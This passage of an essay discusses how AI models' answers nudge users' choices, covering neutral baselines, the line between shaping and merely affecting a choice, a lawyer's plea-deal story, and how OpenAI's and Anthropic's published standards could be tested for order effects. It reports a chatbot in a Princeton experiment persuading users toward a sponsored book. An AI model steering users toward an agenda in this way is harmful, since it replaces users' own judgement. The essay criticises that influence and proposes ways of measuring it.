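One possible baseline is what users would have chosen if they had never asked the assistant. Researchers can measure it by randomly leaving some people without the assistant, as the malaria donation study did. But those people would see the order of a search page or a shop instead, so this baseline isn't free of frames. It also counts good advice as a departure from neutrality, even when the advice gets a user to switch from an overpriced contract and the user is glad of it, as most would be. Refusing to answer doesn't restore this baseline, since the user has spent time asking and may take the refusal as a hint.

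If the order is random, half of the 30% who follow it would see Plan A first, so A would get 40% + 15% = 55% on average. Each actual answer would still put A's share 15 points above or below that average. The average can also mislead, and Goldin and Reck use a referendum to show how. Suppose 50% of voters would say yes however the question is worded, 20% would say no, and 30% follow the wording. Randomizing the wording gives 65% for yes, which falls short of a two-thirds requirement, although 71% of the voters with a settled view are in favour.

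One baseline is what a user would choose if informed and unhurried. This is closest to what Thaler and Sunstein mean by a good choice, since they describe inferior choices as ones people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. On this baseline, a firm recommendation can be neutral. If all the users who follow the order would prefer Plan A once they understood both plans, putting A first gives everyone the right plan, while a random order gives 15 in 100 the wrong one. A refusal usually fails this test because it leaves people no better informed, though it can be better than a false answer.

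It is hard to find out what the informed chooser would want. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that the informed-chooser standard conflicts with behavioural economists' own finding that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives. *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, by Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, defines a unique "transparent" way to present a choice between gambles or between payments at different dates. This works because such options consist of amounts, probabilities and dates, but nobody has an equivalent list of everything that matters about a phone plan.

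Sunstein has defended nudges that make people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2024) accepts that this test is hard to apply in some cases, which may require looking at what informed, active choosers select. One such case is a nudge that shapes what people later prefer. A user who gets used to Plan A may be happy with it a year later but might have been equally happy with Plan B, so an answer could list either plan first and pass the test. Thaler and Sunstein's suggestion of choosing the rule that the fewest people opt out of has a similar weakness, because it counts people who can't be bothered to opt out as satisfied.

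The choice a well-informed user would make is the baseline that best matches what people want when they ask for help, but it is the hardest to establish. The choice a user would have made without asking is easier to measure, but comparing against it shows only how much an assistant changed choices, and some of those changes will have done users good.

### Shaping a choice and merely affecting it

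*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes at length a 2010 essay by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who accept that influence is often unavoidable but deny that all influence is alike. They take people's autonomy to be the control they have over their own evaluations and deliberation. In their view, facts and valid arguments respect that control, whereas exploiting inattention or fear of loss replaces the person's judgement with somebody else's, even when the person is free to choose otherwise and ends up better off.

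Their example is a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for viewers to notice. They think this could threaten liberty more than a fine for not wearing a seat belt, because the driver knows about the rule and decides to obey it. They concede that shaping choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they insist on an important difference between shaping choices on purpose and choices being affected by how things happen to be arranged.

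On this view, the persuading chatbot in the Princeton ebook experiment did something wrong that a model that tends to recommend the first hotel card does not. The distinction gets harder to apply once a company knows about the tendency. A company that measures a 26-point preference for the first card, earns nothing from it and leaves it alone has decided to let the effect continue, even though it didn't set out to control anyone.

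Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, argues that nudging is permissible because it is inevitable, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This excuses a cafeteria director for putting the food in some order, but not for choosing an order that makes people obese, because she could have picked another. Thaler and Sunstein likewise treat the inevitability of some arrangement as a reason to choose a good one.

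The argument also justifies less steering than it might appear to. In the Princeton experiment, some book had to come first, so the roughly 7 points that a sponsored book gained from its position were hard to avoid, but the chatbot could easily have left out the persuasion that added another 34 points.

### Human advisers do it too

Lichtenberg's main evidence that information is never neutral is a story the lawyer William Simon published in 1991. His client, Mrs Jones, was charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident and had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon refused to decide for her. He described the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and ended by saying that it wouldn't be "total justice", after which she was ready to turn it down.

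A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations. He put the disadvantages of a trial last, described the remote possibility of jail in slightly more detail and left out the remark about justice. Mrs Jones took the deal.

Lichtenberg concludes that the order and manner of presenting facts can matter as much as the facts. The story illustrates this well but is weak evidence about order, because several things changed at once and the second lawyer had been visibly astonished by her first decision. Her point that advisers have to select holds more widely. For example, researchers in rural Ethiopia showed a true short film about villagers who had escaped poverty, but a film about people who had tried and failed would also have been true.

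Lawyers and friends also steer people in this way, so it is unreasonable to demand that an assistant have no influence at all. But assistants can still be criticised for the kinds of influence that people criticise in a lawyer, such as hiding a commission or a serious drawback. Simon had only one conversation with Mrs Jones, while a developer can test a model's advice by asking the same question a thousand times with the pros and cons in either order. Because this is so easy to do, developers have little excuse for not knowing what effect the order has.

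### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users "make their own best decisions", which includes being objective by default and avoiding "steering users with an agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the rules also forbid steering by selective emphasis. Developers who build on the models may change their style or give them a specialised role, but may not have them pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. The February 2025 version of the Spec counted refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible form of steering.

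Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It is closer to Hausman and Welch because it focuses on the means of influence. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, offer balanced perspectives and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It should usually volunteer information users would want, which applies directly to the silence about the cheaper roaming plan. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

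Some of these standards are much easier to test than others.

| Standard | A possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No steering with an agenda (OpenAI) | Compare answers with and without a sponsor in the instructions | Misses any agenda the model acquired in training |
| No selective emphasis (OpenAI) | Count how many known drawbacks of each option the answer mentions | Someone has to compile the drawbacks and judge which matter |
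| Users make their own best decisions (OpenAI) | Compare the choices of people with and without the assistant | Needs tasks where the best option is known |
| Volunteering useful information (Anthropic) | Plant a clearly better option and see whether the answer mentions it | Covers only cases where "better" is clear |
| No influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing (Anthropic) | Disclose the influence afterwards and see whether users change their choice | Users may keep a choice out of inertia |

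Neither company's standards, as described here, limit how much presentation may change what users choose. A model that listed plans in the order the user pasted them would have no agenda, conceal nothing and use no manipulative argument, but it could still produce the gap between 70% and 40%. OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Spec with expert-reviewed prompts, scenarios and a pilot study of more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative. But a reviewer who reads one answer at a time can't detect an order effect, because each answer may be fair on its own.

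A developer could set a simple standard for order by promising that, when the model has no reason to rank the options, listing one first will add no more than, say, 3 percentage points to its share of users' choices. Testing this wouldn't require anyone to decide which option users really preferred, and with about 4,400 conversations for each order, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53%.
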